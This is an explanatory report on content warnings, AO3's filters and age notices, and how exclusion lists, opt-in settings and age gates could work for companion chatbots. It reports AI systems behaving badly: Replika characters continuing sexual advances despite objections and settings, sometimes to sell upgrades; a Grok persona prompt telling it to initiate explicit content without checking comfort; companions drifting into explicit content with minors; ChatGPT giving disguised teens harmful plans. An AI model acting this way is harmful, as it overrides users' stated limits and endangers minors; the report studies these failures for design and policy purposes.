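Warnings made people more anxious beforehand and did not improve how they felt afterwards. The difference in anxiety beforehand was d = 0.43. If anxiety follows a bell curve, this means the average person who got a warning was more anxious than about two thirds of those who did not. The published version describes the findings on avoidance as mixed, with warnings either having no effect or, in some circumstances, drawing people towards the content. APS calls this attraction a "forbidden fruit" effect.

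More recent research has mostly asked people what they think of warnings, and they like them. In Germany, *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) found that students favoured warnings, but that their beliefs about the effects did not match the experiments. In a national Australian survey, *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* (2025), young people and people with lived experience rated content warnings as more helpful than other respondents did. Participants in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026) said that warnings let them choose whether to look if the warning named the content, and one reported scrolling past. These reports do not show how often people avoid content, but they are a reason not to assume that nobody does.

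### Why a search filter is different from a warning in a laboratory

In most of the experiments, researchers warned people and measured their reactions immediately, in a single session. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a review by suicide prevention researchers, adds that the participants were mostly adults in Western countries and that the meta-analysis left out general labels such as film ratings. The meta-analysis covered warnings that the material ahead might bring back bad memories.

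An AO3 reader who filters out a theme doesn't see stories labelled with it, so no warning about the theme can make them anxious or tempt them to read. They still have millions of other stories to choose from. The filter depends almost entirely on authors labelling their stories correctly, which the experiments did not test.

The meta-analysis is more relevant to a reader who has set no filter and comes across a warning while browsing. Such a reader may well open the story anyway. Someone who expects a death and goes ahead has made an informed choice, even if the death is just as upsetting as it would have been without the warning. Warnings can therefore succeed in informing willing adults about a story's content without protecting anyone's mental health. Bridgland and her co-authors argue that avoiding reminders of trauma can make post-traumatic stress worse, so even a perfect filter might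 not be good for everyone who uses it.

### From warnings to exclusion lists

A companion chatbot has no finished text, so the creator of a character can warn only about themes built into the description, such as a violent past. The nearest equivalent to a warning on a story is for the company to generate a reply, check it, and ask the user before showing it. This warning would describe text that already exists, but it would interrupt the story, and the experiments suggest that it would often make users anxious without changing whether they read the reply.

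The AO3 filter is a better precedent for chatbots, where it becomes an exclusion list of themes that users want left out. The company's software adds the list to the input for every reply and may also check the replies with a classifier. Because the list changes what the model writes, a user who excludes infidelity can have much the same story without it. A reader who filters out infidelity on AO3 loses every story tagged with it, including some they would otherwise have loved, because the filter only hides what authors have already written.

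An exclusion list also avoids some of the disagreement that Wiegmann and colleagues found among their readers, because a private exclusion has to fit only one person, while an official warning has to mean the same thing to everyone. A user could, for example, allow hospital scenes but exclude deathbeds. A language model can also recognise many synonyms without the help of tag wranglers.

The company still has to know what the user means. Nelson and Watson describe a flowchart on E-Hentai, a site for sexually explicit comics, that separates several kinds of infidelity by whether the partner knows and agrees. A user who types "no cheating" has not specified which kinds to exclude. The company could ask one or two such questions when the user adds a theme, which would be easier than guessing in the middle of a scene.

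Whether exclusion lists work depends on how often a model breaks them after hundreds of messages. Companies would have to measure this in long conversations, including ones where the user pushes towards an excluded theme. Tests of whether models recognise a theme give only a rough indication, because a model can recognise a theme and still write about it. In the 2024 passage study, Wiegmann and colleagues tested 11 classifiers, including GPT-4, on sets in which half of the passages needed a warning. Most averaged 60% to 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and errors were more common on passages that the human readers had disagreed about. Today's models are much stronger and would presumably do better.

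Exclusions are likely to fail more often as a conversation gets longer, for two reasons. If the user stated the exclusion in the chat itself, it may eventually drop out of the recent messages that the software passes to the model. Keeping the list of exclusions in the settings and adding it to every input solves this. A long story that is clearly heading towards a theme may also outweigh one line that forbids it, and this problem is harder to solve.

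A company could deal with this uncertainty as AO3 does, by enforcing a few labels and leaving the rest to best efforts. It would thoroughly test a short list of common exclusions, publish their failure rates as it would for a Teen limit, and guarantee a minimum standard for them. Users could add other themes in their own words, with a clear notice that the chatbot will try to avoid them but may not succeed. Without that notice, users might reasonably assume that the chatbot will exclude every theme on their list equally reliably.

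### When the user steers towards an excluded theme

Suppose a user starts a romance set at a royal court and excludes sexual coercion. Three weeks later, the user writes that a duke has offered to cancel the heroine's family debts if she becomes his mistress. In the next message, the duke sends for her.

The offer alone is probably not a breach. By AO3's standard, a threat is a reference to coercion, and only a scene that shows coercion would need a warning. But the second message makes such a scene the obvious continuation. The messages would look the same whether the user had changed their mind, had forgotten about the list, or wanted the heroine to outwit the duke.

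If the chatbot treats the latest message as permission, the exclusion does not apply in the situation it was meant for. A flat refusal is not much better, because it stops adults from changing their own choice and ruins the story for someone who only wanted the heroine to escape.

The chatbot could instead continue the story without the excluded content. For example, the heroine might refuse, or a messenger might arrive. If the user then pushes towards the scene again, the chatbot should step out of the story, say that the user's settings exclude sexual coercion, and offer a link to change them. The list should change only when the user edits it in the settings, not because of anything a character says or does in the story.

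This rule errs towards keeping the exclusion, because a chatbot that wrongly holds back wastes only a minute of the user's time, while one that wrongly goes ahead has already shown them the scene. A missed warning is worse than an unnecessary one for the same reason. The rule can protect users only from what the model adds, not from what they write themselves. Users who have changed their minds can take the theme off the list, much as an AO3 reader clears a filter to see the stories it was hiding.

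## Opt-in settings and who starts the sexual content

An opt-in is an arrangement in which sexual content stays off until the user takes a step to allow it, such as clicking through a notice or turning on a content setting. People who take that step may mean any of three things:

- Permission: they accept that they may see sexual content.
- A request: they want some now, in this story.
- Consent to what happens next: they agree to a particular development, and can still change their mind.

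Someone who turns off a search engine's safe-search filter has allowed explicit results but hasn't searched for any. The difference between allowing sexual content and asking for it rarely matters with a finished story, but it matters a great deal with a chatbot, because the character can bring up sex with a user who only meant to allow it.

### AO3's notice, filters and muting

AO3 shows an adult content notice before any work in the upper tier of ratings. AO3 explains that readers who click "Yes, Continue" agree to access a work that may contain adult content. The notice is on by default for new accounts, and registered users can turn it off. Until they do, they have to agree separately for each work.

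Readers must opt in to open an adult work on AO3, but the work appears in lists and search results unless they exclude it. A June post in AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* series (2025) explains how to exclude works. A panel beside each list lets readers filter out works by rating, warning or tag. Putting a minus sign before a word excludes works that have it in their title, tags, summary or main notes, but this does not search the story itself. Muting a user hides everything that person has posted, including comments. To hide a single work, a reader has to add a line of code to a "site skin", which changes how AO3 looks to that reader alone.

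AO3 cannot save filters, so they reset whenever a reader opens a new search or list, although the reader can bookmark a filtered page in the browser. The notice therefore warns anyone who forgets to filter.

AO3 does not recommend stories. Readers find them by searching, browsing or following a link, and those who search or browse will normally have seen the rating and tags before they click. A reader requests the sexual content by choosing the story and gives permission by clicking through the notice. The author has already decided what happens in the story, and a reader who has second thoughts can close the page.

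The volunteers hold that "each user is responsible for their own browsing experience", but more than 15% of the complaints they receive each year are about works that offend someone without breaking any rules.

### What a chatbot's switch controls

Some chatbot settings work much like AO3's notice. FictionLab, a small AI fiction service, has a "Show Mature Content (18+)" switch in its browsing settings. Turning it on opens a prompt asking whether the user is 18 or over.

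Other switches apply to the conversation itself. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four companion chatbot companies to describe their services as they were between July and September 2025. According to its report, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai and Chub AI let users turn "not safe for work" material on and off. Nomi had users describe a companion's preferences and boundaries. Character.AI filtered such material for everyone, and more strictly for minors. The regulator did not test the companies' answers.

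ChatGPT has a setting that reduces sensitive content rather than enabling it. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the setting is on by default for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and turning it off removes only that one safeguard. No one would assume that a parent who turns it off is asking for sexual content.

An on/off switch for adult material is easier to misread. Turning it on clearly permits such material, but users cannot tell from the label whether the character will now raise the subject. That depends largely on the instructions the company adds to the model's input, which users normally cannot see.

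404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that the website of xAI's chatbot Grok was exposing the instructions for its characters, including Ani, an animated girlfriend. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes an instruction for Ani to "be explicit and initiate". An unofficial copy published online, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, has the same phrase followed by "most of the time". It also instructs the model to avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a topic, because this "feels unnatural". xAI may have changed the wording since.

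Ani also had a separate adult mode. Euronews (2025) quoted Grok's reply that the mode "requires explicit user commands to unlock", though a chatbot's account of its own settings is weak evidence. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, reported that an employee got Ani to talk about sex with "minimal testing" before turning the mode on. The employee was trying to get this result, so the test does not show that Ani would have raised the subject first, but it does suggest that the setting controlled only part of the sexual content.

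### Unwanted advances

The most detailed evidence on characters that start sexual content unasked comes from reviews of Replika, an app marketed as "a companion who cares". In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews posted on the US Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and used a program to keep only those with a negative tone, which left 35,105.

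Two people then labelled 500 of these reviews for complaints of sexual harassment by the app, and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, labelled all 35,105 and flagged 1,040. The researchers read the flagged reviews, rejected 240 as false alarms and sorted the remaining 800 into overlapping groups by what users described.

| What the user described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
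|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued despite objections | 177 | 22% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13% |
| Advances followed by an offer of a paid upgrade | 93 | 12% |
| Settings or commands that failed to stop it | 85 | 11% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 10% |
| Disturbing roleplay | 23 | 3% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 40% |

Replika users could choose a relationship such as friend, mentor or romantic partner, vote down replies they disliked and tell the character to stop. Reviewers complained that all of these controls failed. One had picked "brother" to avoid advances and got them anyway, as did some people who had paid for a non-romantic mode. Others had agreed to romance by paying for the romantic partner, but found it far more sexual than they wanted.

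In the complaints about upgrades, the character typically turned flirtatious or sent a blurred picture, and the app then offered a subscription to continue or to see the picture. One user reported such an offer by the seventh message. Although the character could bring up sex on the free version, a crude keyword filter reserved sexual topics for users who subscribed. The filter could also stop free users from discussing a sexual problem they wanted help with.

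The reviews show that hundreds of people had the same kind of complaint about Replika, and that dozens had tried to use the controls. The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of the reviews collected, but that figure does not measure how often Replika made unwanted advances. People who leave reviews are not typical users, and a review does not show what its author had typed beforehand. The researchers had no information on users' age or gender. They also checked only the reviews that the model flagged, so the count leaves out any complaints the model missed.

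The timing suggests that the company's decisions affected how often users complained. Complaints peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022, when Replika introduced erotic selfies for male avatars. The paper's text gives the date as December 2023, but its data end before then and its timeline indicates 2022. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted erotic roleplay in early 2023, although news coverage may also have affected who left reviews.

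More recent evidence is thinner. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study about leaving AI companions, describes a woman whose companion turned every topic sexual and, when she complained, told her their relationship had already reached that stage. A few interviews cannot show how common this is, but Replika's reviewers were evidently not the only users affected.

Character.AI's users have complained on Reddit about both too little intimacy and too much. Some resent a filter that can block even a kiss or a hug with a character they think of as a husband. Others are tired of characters that fall in love within minutes, become possessive or force themselves on the user, which asexual and aromantic users find particularly unpleasant. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,383 Reddit posts by people in romances with AI. Between 2017 and 2025, the discussion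 shifted from happy relationships to platform governance, technical problems and real-world consequences.

Complaints of too little intimacy and too much can both be true, because a filter that limits how explicit a reply can be does not stop a character from flirting first. A Character.AI character could flirt constantly with a user and then have the filter block the scene that followed. Chatbots need separate controls for how explicit a scene may become and who may start it.

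### Audits that do not record who started

Outside testers have also examined companion apps, but their results rarely show who starts the sexual content. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers from an advocacy group spent about 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI characters through accounts registered to minors. They recorded 669 harmful replies and classed 296 of them, about one every ten minutes, as grooming or sexual exploitation.

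The researchers raised sensitive topics in some conversations and the characters did so in others, but the group did not count these separately. It also chose the 26 most inventive characters for longer conversations, so the totals reflect those characters more than the rest. The audit is strong evidence that the filter for minors was failing at the time, but it does not show how often characters made unprompted advances.

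Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found in January that Grok's companions became less safe over long use. Even the ones built for teenagers eventually began answering in the voices of the adult companions, with explicit content, so a short test would miss the problem.

A better audit would use adult accounts with the setting on and have testers follow ordinary plots for several hundred messages without asking for sex. It would then report the share of conversations in which the character wrote the first sexual message. No published audit seems to have done this. Counting explicit replies would not show who started the sexual content, because the count would be high on any app that gave adult users what they asked for.

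### Why a character might start unasked

Instructions like Ani's are the simplest explanation, but training is another. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all told eSafety that they used past conversations to fine-tune their models, which means training them further on selected examples. If the heaviest users mostly want romance or sex, their conversations could influence the responses everyone else gets. Earlier research reported that Replika's main users were young men, and Namvarpour and colleagues raise the related concern that feedback from one group may produce a companion that suits others badly.

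Fan fiction may also play a part. Character.AI users have noticed that the flirting reads like stories on Wattpad or AO3, and some suspect that the model learned it there. This is a guess, but a model trained on many romances would plausibly tend to continue an ambiguous scene as a romance. A user who chose a detective character may then get the kind of plot that AO3 readers choose for themselves.

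### A workplace drama with the setting on

Suppose a user turned on the adult setting in March for a love story, then starts a new story in April. The user plays an architect whose firm is about to lose a contract, and a new character, Martin, is a colleague who may have leaked the drawings. Ten messages in, the user writes that everyone else has gone home and asks Martin to stay and explain himself.

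If the company treats the setting as a ceiling, the setting allows sexual content only when the user asks for it, so it has no effect yet. Martin can confess, lie or blame someone else. If the user later writes that the architect kisses him, the scene can become sexual, up to the limit.

If the company treats the setting as an instruction, its software adds a line telling the model to pursue sexual content. Two colleagues alone in an office at night are now an obvious opportunity for that, so Martin makes an advance. The user has to play along, refuse or leave, and the scene is no longer about the stolen drawings. Refusing may not help much, because if the user writes that the architect steps back and reminds Martin that they work together, the model could continue the scene as romantic tension and have him try again. The advance also stays in the conversation and influences later replies.

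The user did the same thing in both versions, which differ only in a line that the company wrote and the user probably never saw.

Even with a ceiling, a chatbot needs a rule for what counts as a request for sexual content. Suppose the architect remarks that Martin looks good in his new jacket. Martin can reasonably flirt back, but the remark is not a request for a sex scene. One workable rule is that a reply should be no more sexual than what the user has already written or plainly asked for. The comparison has to be with the user's own messages, because if each reply could go slightly further than the last, the story could reach the ceiling in twenty replies even if the user typed only "he nods".

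The main objection to this rule is that some adults may want the character to take the lead. Having to write every step first would spoil the story for them.

The company could meet this objection by asking the user separately, at the start of each story, whether the character may begin sexual scenes. A user who says yes has requested them in advance. The choice should apply only to that story and character, not the whole account, because someone who wants a domineering mafia boss in one story may want an ordinary colleague in another.

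### Default-off and renewal

Namvarpour and colleagues recommend designing companions around affirmative consent, an idea from feminist writing on sexual violence which holds that consent should be voluntary, informed, specific, possible to withdraw and unburdensome. A permanent account-wide switch is unburdensome but hardly specific, and adding a prompt before every sexual reply would fix that but quickly become a nuisance.

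The case for leaving sexual content off by default is that many people use companion chatbots for something else. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion communities on Reddit, found that sexual roleplay was the main subject of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with companions. Companionship and romance were each the main subject of about six times as many. Some of these communities ban explicit material and people may be shy about discussing it, so the figure probably understates private use. Even so, leaving sexual content off by default spares people who came for company from advances they did not expect, and an adult who wants it needs only one step to turn it on.

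Turning sexual content off by default is also much milder than removing the option. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, many users felt a loss, and the company later reversed the decision. But a default helps only if the company enforces it. Replika users who chose "friend" had already asked for no romance, and the company did not always enforce that choice.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) argues that companies should not leave decisions about acceptable roleplay to users alone, particularly when sexual content is involved. AO3 leaves such decisions to readers, who can check a story's labels before reading it. A chatbot user can't check labels for replies that haven't been written yet, so the company has to take on more of the decision-making.

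It is less clear how often a user should have to renew the choice. By default, AO3 asks again at each adult work, and the closest equivalent for a chatbot would be to ask at the start of each session. But someone who opens a companion app five times a day would see about 150 prompts a month and would probably soon click through them without reading. There seems to be no study of how quickly this happens on companion apps. AO3 lets registered users turn its notice off, so people who no longer read it can at least stop seeing it.

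Treating the setting as an upper limit removes most of the need for confirmation prompts. The permission can stay on while each session starts without sexual content, whatever happened in the last one. A user who wants to resume last night's scene can write its next line, which serves as a new request, and one who wants to talk about a bad day at work can do that instead. The company then only has to ask, at the start of each new story, whether the character may initiate sexual content.

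### Withdrawal in mid-scene

An AO3 reader can withdraw by leaving the page. Alex Cardinell, the founder of Nomi, similarly argues in The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* that chatbot users can withdraw consent "extremely safely by just closing the app".

A user can always end the scene for the moment by closing the app, but the conversation is normally still there when they return, and the model will continue from it. Common Sense Media found that Grok even sent push notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenarios. Closing the app also does little for a user who wants to stop the sex but continue the story.

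Users therefore need a way to stop a scene from inside the conversation. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether language models keep to an assigned role, includes a rule that the model should stay in character through ordinary fictional conflict but de-escalate immediately if the player uses an agreed safeword, asks to pause or stop, mentions being uncomfortable or shows real distress. The model breaks the rule if it ignores the signal or uses it against the player as a weakness within the story. A company could run this test before releasing a model.

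It can be hard to tell whether a "no" comes from the user or the character, because adults sometimes write scenes in which a character protests and the user wants the scene to continue. A safeword solves this for users who have set one up. For everyone else, the safer rule is to treat "stop" as real and ask outside the story if it is unclear, since a mistaken pause interrupts the scene for only one message. Many users who reviewed Replika had plainly said "no" or "stop", and the chatbot kept making advances.

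A stop button outside the conversation would be more reliable still, because it would not depend on the model understanding the user. Pressing it should turn off the content setting and remove the scene from the text the software passes to the model. The software should also delete any stored note that describes the scene as a stage the relationship has reached. Otherwise, the character could bring the scene up again the next day.

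## Age gates and how well they work

An opt-in shows whether a user wants sexual content, but a 15-year-old who wants it can click "Yes, Continue" too. An age gate is meant to check whether the user is old enough, and the kinds in use differ mainly in how much they rely on the user's honesty.

### Kinds of age gate

Archives and chatbots can choose from six kinds:

- Minimum age: the terms of service bar people below a certain age from holding an account, and the operator closes an account if it learns that the owner is too young.
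- Notice: visitors agree to see adult content and click through.
- Self-declaration: users type a date of birth or say that they are over 18, and the site accepts the answer.
- Verification: the operator or a contractor checks the user's age against a record, such as a passport, a credit card or a bank account.
- Estimation: software estimates the user's age from a selfie or from the online history of an email address.
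- Prediction: software infers the user's age from what they do on the service, which on a chatbot includes what they write.

Age assurance covers age verification, estimation and prediction. According to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, seven methods can be "highly effective" at telling adults from children: photo ID matching, credit card checks, open banking, checks with mobile networks, digital identity services, and estimation from faces or from email addresses. Self-declaration cannot, presumably because a child only has to type an earlier year of birth. Prediction is not on the list either. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some prediction systems, which may have failed to identify large numbers of children on social media.

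AO3 uses a minimum age and a notice. Account holders must be at least 13, or up to 16 in some European countries. The age of 13 comes from an American law on children's data. That law does not apply to AO3, because AO3 is a nonprofit that sells no data, but AO3 follows the same limit by policy. If someone reports an underage account and volunteers confirm the violation, they suspend the account. The owner can ask for it back once old enough.

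This policy does nothing to keep teenagers away from explicit stories, so the notice is the only barrier. It asks readers whether they agree to see adult content, not how old they are. This makes it weaker than self-declaration, because a 15-year-old can click through without lying about their age.

### AO3's refusal to verify ages

The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), which runs AO3, has decided against anything stricter. On 5 November, OTW (2025) told users that "we do not intend to introduce age verification on our projects". It argued that age verification laws create barriers to information, hamper free speech and threaten privacy. In August 2024 it had called the technology unreliable and predicted "extreme privacy and security risks" even if the technology improved. These reasons do not include a claim that the notice already keeps minors out.

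OTW also wrote in November 2025 that the new laws did not currently affect AO3, so it did not face a fine for refusing. It promised to tell users if that changed. Aris, a volunteer news moderator, repeated the promise in July 2026 in *Comment on 2026 OTW Elections Candidates Announcement*, and wrote that the legal committee was still watching for threats, but did not mention age verification.

### Teenagers who read explicit fan fiction

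Teenagers read explicit fan fiction, but AO3 cannot easily count them. Its account database may hold a username, an email address, an IP address and a scrambled password, according to a list OTW published in October 2026. The list does not include a date of birth, and AO3 has even less information about visitors without accounts.

AO3 also cannot tell from clicks how many minors its notice turns away, because a reader who leaves at the notice may be a 14-year-old with second thoughts or an adult who opened the wrong story. Researchers could survey teenagers about what they did, but fan fiction surveys tend to reach small, unrepresentative groups. A better method would be to follow a representative group of children and record which pages they open, as Ofcom has done for pornography sites.

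### What age checks did on British pornography sites

The best evidence on stricter gates comes from the UK, where pornography sites that host users' uploads had to introduce effective age checks by July 2025. That evidence covers images and video, because the UK's definition of pornographic content excludes text-only material.

Visits to popular pornography sites fell sharply as soon as the UK's age checks took effect, while use of software to bypass them surged, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*. PC Pro's *The VPN hunt is on* (2026) put the fall at a third over three months, but said nobody could tell how many of the missing visitors were minors. Some were surely adults who did not want to show their face or passport. Others may have used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a British visitor appear to be in another country.

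Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) avoids this problem by covering only children. Between October 2025 and March 2026, researchers tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14, chosen to represent the country. In a 28-day period, 54 of them, or 8%, opened at least one pornography site. Of those, 26 opened at least one site without an age check and so probably saw pornography. The rest opened only sites with age checks.

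Of 4,062 visits, 65% lasted less than 10 seconds and another 22% lasted between 10 and 30 seconds. Ofcom interprets this as many children moving from site to site, looking for one that would let them in, and some histories fit this. In an earlier round of the research, one 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub, for 26 minutes. In the later round, he visited 25 sites for about an hour in total, nearly half of it on one site with no age check. Another 14-year-old searched for "video for age verification", apparently hoping to hold a recording up to the camera. Many services use liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, to prevent this.

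The study has several weaknesses. Ofcom changed its methods after the earlier round, so there is no comparable figure from before the checks. The children knew they were being tracked. On iPhones and iPads, switching on a personal VPN switched off the tracker, so some of the most successful workarounds may be missing. Ofcom also excluded from the totals one child who had spent almost 16 hours on these sites in a month.

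It also leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are probably the minors most interested in a romantic chatbot. Around one in ten of them spent time on dating services with age checks in December 2025, and Ofcom concluded that the checks had made little difference to older teenagers by then. Some dating services have since begun adding liveness detection and stricter thresholds.

Few children admit to getting around age gates, though Ofcom warns that they may under-report it. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports survey results in which 5% of children said they had got around a gate and 16% thought they could. A quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, though not necessarily to get around a gate.

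An age gate can work on one site without doing much for children overall. By June 2026, 64 of the UK's 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks and another ten blocked British visitors, which left 26 open. About 90% of the busier sites had checks, compared with 25% or fewer of the quieter ones. Of the 257 sites that children in the tracking study visited, 47% were open. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Pornhub's checks. On social media, where many services rely on prediction, Ofcom found no change in the share of children who encountered harmful content. *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) reported in October that the amount of harm from social media had not changed significantly either.

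Companion chatbots have the same problem. Hundreds of apps sell romance or sex, many of them small, so a teenager turned away by Character.AI can find a less careful one with a single search. Koh (2026), in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, expects teenagers to switch apps this way unless all chatbots face a consistent rule.

### Where the gate stands

The British sites also differ in how much visitors see before the check. Some use a "front gate", which shows a blank page. Others show blurred pictures, or clear but non-pornographic ones, and ask for proof of age when the visitor clicks. A few let a video play and stop it when nudity begins.

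Children in the tracking study spent a total of 11 hours 41 minutes on sites that showed clear pictures before the age gate, compared with 5 hours 39 minutes on sites with a front gate, even though sites with a front gate were about three times as common. The popularity of particular sites may explain some of the difference. Still, it makes sense that a child who can see what is behind the gate will stay longer and try harder to get past it.

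AO3's notice is closer to the picture gate, because readers see the summary and tags before they reach it. A chatbot company could similarly check everyone's age before the first message, only when someone turns on the adult setting, or only when a conversation becomes sexual. In the last case, the check might come after a teenager has spent an hour building up the scene, and it happens only if the company's classifier detects the sexual content. Ofcom makes a similar point about pornography sites. Unless a site checks age at entry, it has to correctly identify what it may show to visitors it hasn't checked.

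Checking age only when a user turns on the adult setting seems a reasonable compromise. It spares users who never ask for sexual content, and it happens before any sexual scene begins. But the company then has to keep sexual content out of conversations with everyone it hasn't checked.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI tried to add sexual content to ChatGPT, which already had a very large number of teenage users. In September 2025, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), the company announced that it was building an age-prediction system to limit teenagers' access to sexual and other content. A month later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults could generate erotica starting in December. He wrote that the company would "treat adult users like adults" and was confident that it could keep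 minors out of explicit conversations.

OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's erotic mode from December to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed it again. In late March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarised the reasons. Engineers had trained ChatGPT's models to avoid sexual content, and getting them to write it reliably was harder than expected. Training on sexual material also led the models to produce illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. Some employees could not see how the project fitted the company's mission. Some investors thought the "relatively small upside" did not justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

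OpenAI's well-being advisers worried about emotional attachment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, they unanimously opposed the mode. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would do long-term research on explicit chats and attachment before deciding what to do.

ChatGPT's age gate also misclassified users. The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10% for the age-prediction system, but doesn't separate minors classed as adults from adults classed as minors. More usefully, The Decoder reports that the system classed about 12% of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week.

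minors classed as adults = 100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

Twelve million is about the number of registered users AO3 has, of all ages. It is an estimate of how many minors would have got past the prediction system. Fewer would have had sexual conversations, since many would never have turned the mode on. The Decoder also mentions planned age verification for the mode, which might have caught some of those who tried. Adding the 12 million up week after week would mostly count the same teenagers again.

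By AO3's standards, a gate that stops 88% of minors is extremely strict. It was nevertheless one of the reasons for dropping the project.

### Moving the threshold

A company can let fewer minors through without improving its technology if it raises the threshold, which is the estimated age at which the software treats someone as an adult. But a higher threshold will also turn away more adults.

Suppose that software estimates ages from selfies, that its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, and that the standard deviation is three years. About two thirds of its estimates are then within three years of the truth. The chance that someone passes is

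chance of passing = 1 − Φ((threshold − true age) / 3)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a 16-year-old and a threshold of 18, this is 1 − Φ(0.67), or about 25%.

| Threshold | 16-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 21-year-olds who fail | 30-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25% | 37% | 16% | almost none |
| 21 | 5% | 9% | 50% | 0.1% |
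| 25 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 91% | 5% |

If age-estimation software admits everyone it estimates to be 18 or older, more than a third of 17-year-olds get through. Raising the threshold to 25 stops nearly all of them, but it also blocks nine out of ten 21-year-olds. These figures are illustrative, since real software makes larger errors for some people than for others.

Most of the British pornography services that estimate age from faces handle this with a "challenge age", as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. People whose estimated age is below the challenge age have to pass a second check, such as photo ID, to get in. The 21-year-olds in the example could still get in by showing a document.

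The same trade-off applies to age prediction. To reduce the 12 million misclassified minors to 1 million, OpenAI would have had to class no more than 1% of minors as adults. Each extra percentage point of adults wrongly classed as minors would have affected a million people for every 100 million adult users. Neither The Next Web nor The Decoder reports what share of adults the system classed as minors, so it is unclear how far OpenAI could have raised the threshold. Prediction from conversations may be especially inaccurate for users close to 18, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old write about many of the same things.

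### Versions for teenagers

OpenAI kept the age prediction system for a less risky use, ChatGPT for Teens, which it began rolling out on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users get this version automatically if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the rules ban romantic or sexual roleplay and also forbid the chatbot to use romantic language, call itself a friend, or suggest that it has feelings.

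If the system still misses 12% of minors, they get the ordinary version of ChatGPT, which has no adult mode, so the error does much less harm than it would have under the earlier plan. Koh points out that people can also use ChatGPT without an account, and that nobody checks the age they enter if they create one. Google's Gemini also works without an account. Anthropic requires one, and it looks for and disables accounts whose activity suggests the user is under 18.

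In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users it knows or suspects to be minors. This removes the risk of a teen version that does not work, but minors it mistakes for adults can still chat as before.

An age gate only sorts users, so a company can identify minors correctly and still fail to protect them. In ParentsTogether Action's audit of Character.AI, which took place before the ban, testers used accounts registered to minors, and the company's filter for minors still failed. Common Sense Media similarly found that Grok's companions for teenagers drifted into explicit content. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes tests from 2025 in which researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them about drugs and extreme diets, then gave them detailed plans. The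 tests show the same weakness in safeguards for young users, though they did not concern sexual content.

None of these audits measured how many minors get past a gate. To test that, someone would have to sign up as an adult, behave like a teenager and see whether the company noticed. Adults may not imitate teenagers well, and it would be wrong to ask real teenagers to try to reach sexual content. A company with a system that predicts users' ages could instead run it on accounts whose owners' ages it has already verified, and publish how often it mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors. Outsiders could check the results without contacting any users.

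Many minors use AI chatbots for companionship. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children are more likely than adults to use chatbots, and that some children and adults use them for companionship. Ortutay reports that a 2025 Common Sense Media study found that more than 70% of US teenagers had used AI chatbots for companionship and that half used AI companions regularly.

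### The privacy objection

In the autumn of 2026, a security incident at AO3 gave a concrete example of the risk behind OTW's objection to age verification. AO3 went offline on 29 October and stayed down until 15 November. OTW found evidence of the incident soon after the site went down. In updates on OTW's *Organization for Transformative Works Status* (2026), the operators wrote that they had no reason to believe anyone had taken the user database, but could not rule it out. They also assured users that the database contained no real names, because AO3 does not collect them.

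If AO3 had kept copies of passports, the same incident could have connected real people to the explicit stories they wrote or bookmarked. For some, the consequences could be much worse than embarrassment. OTW's November 2025 post mentions the arrests of dozens of writers of danmei, a Chinese genre of romance between men, and Russia's ban on positive depictions of LGBT relationships.

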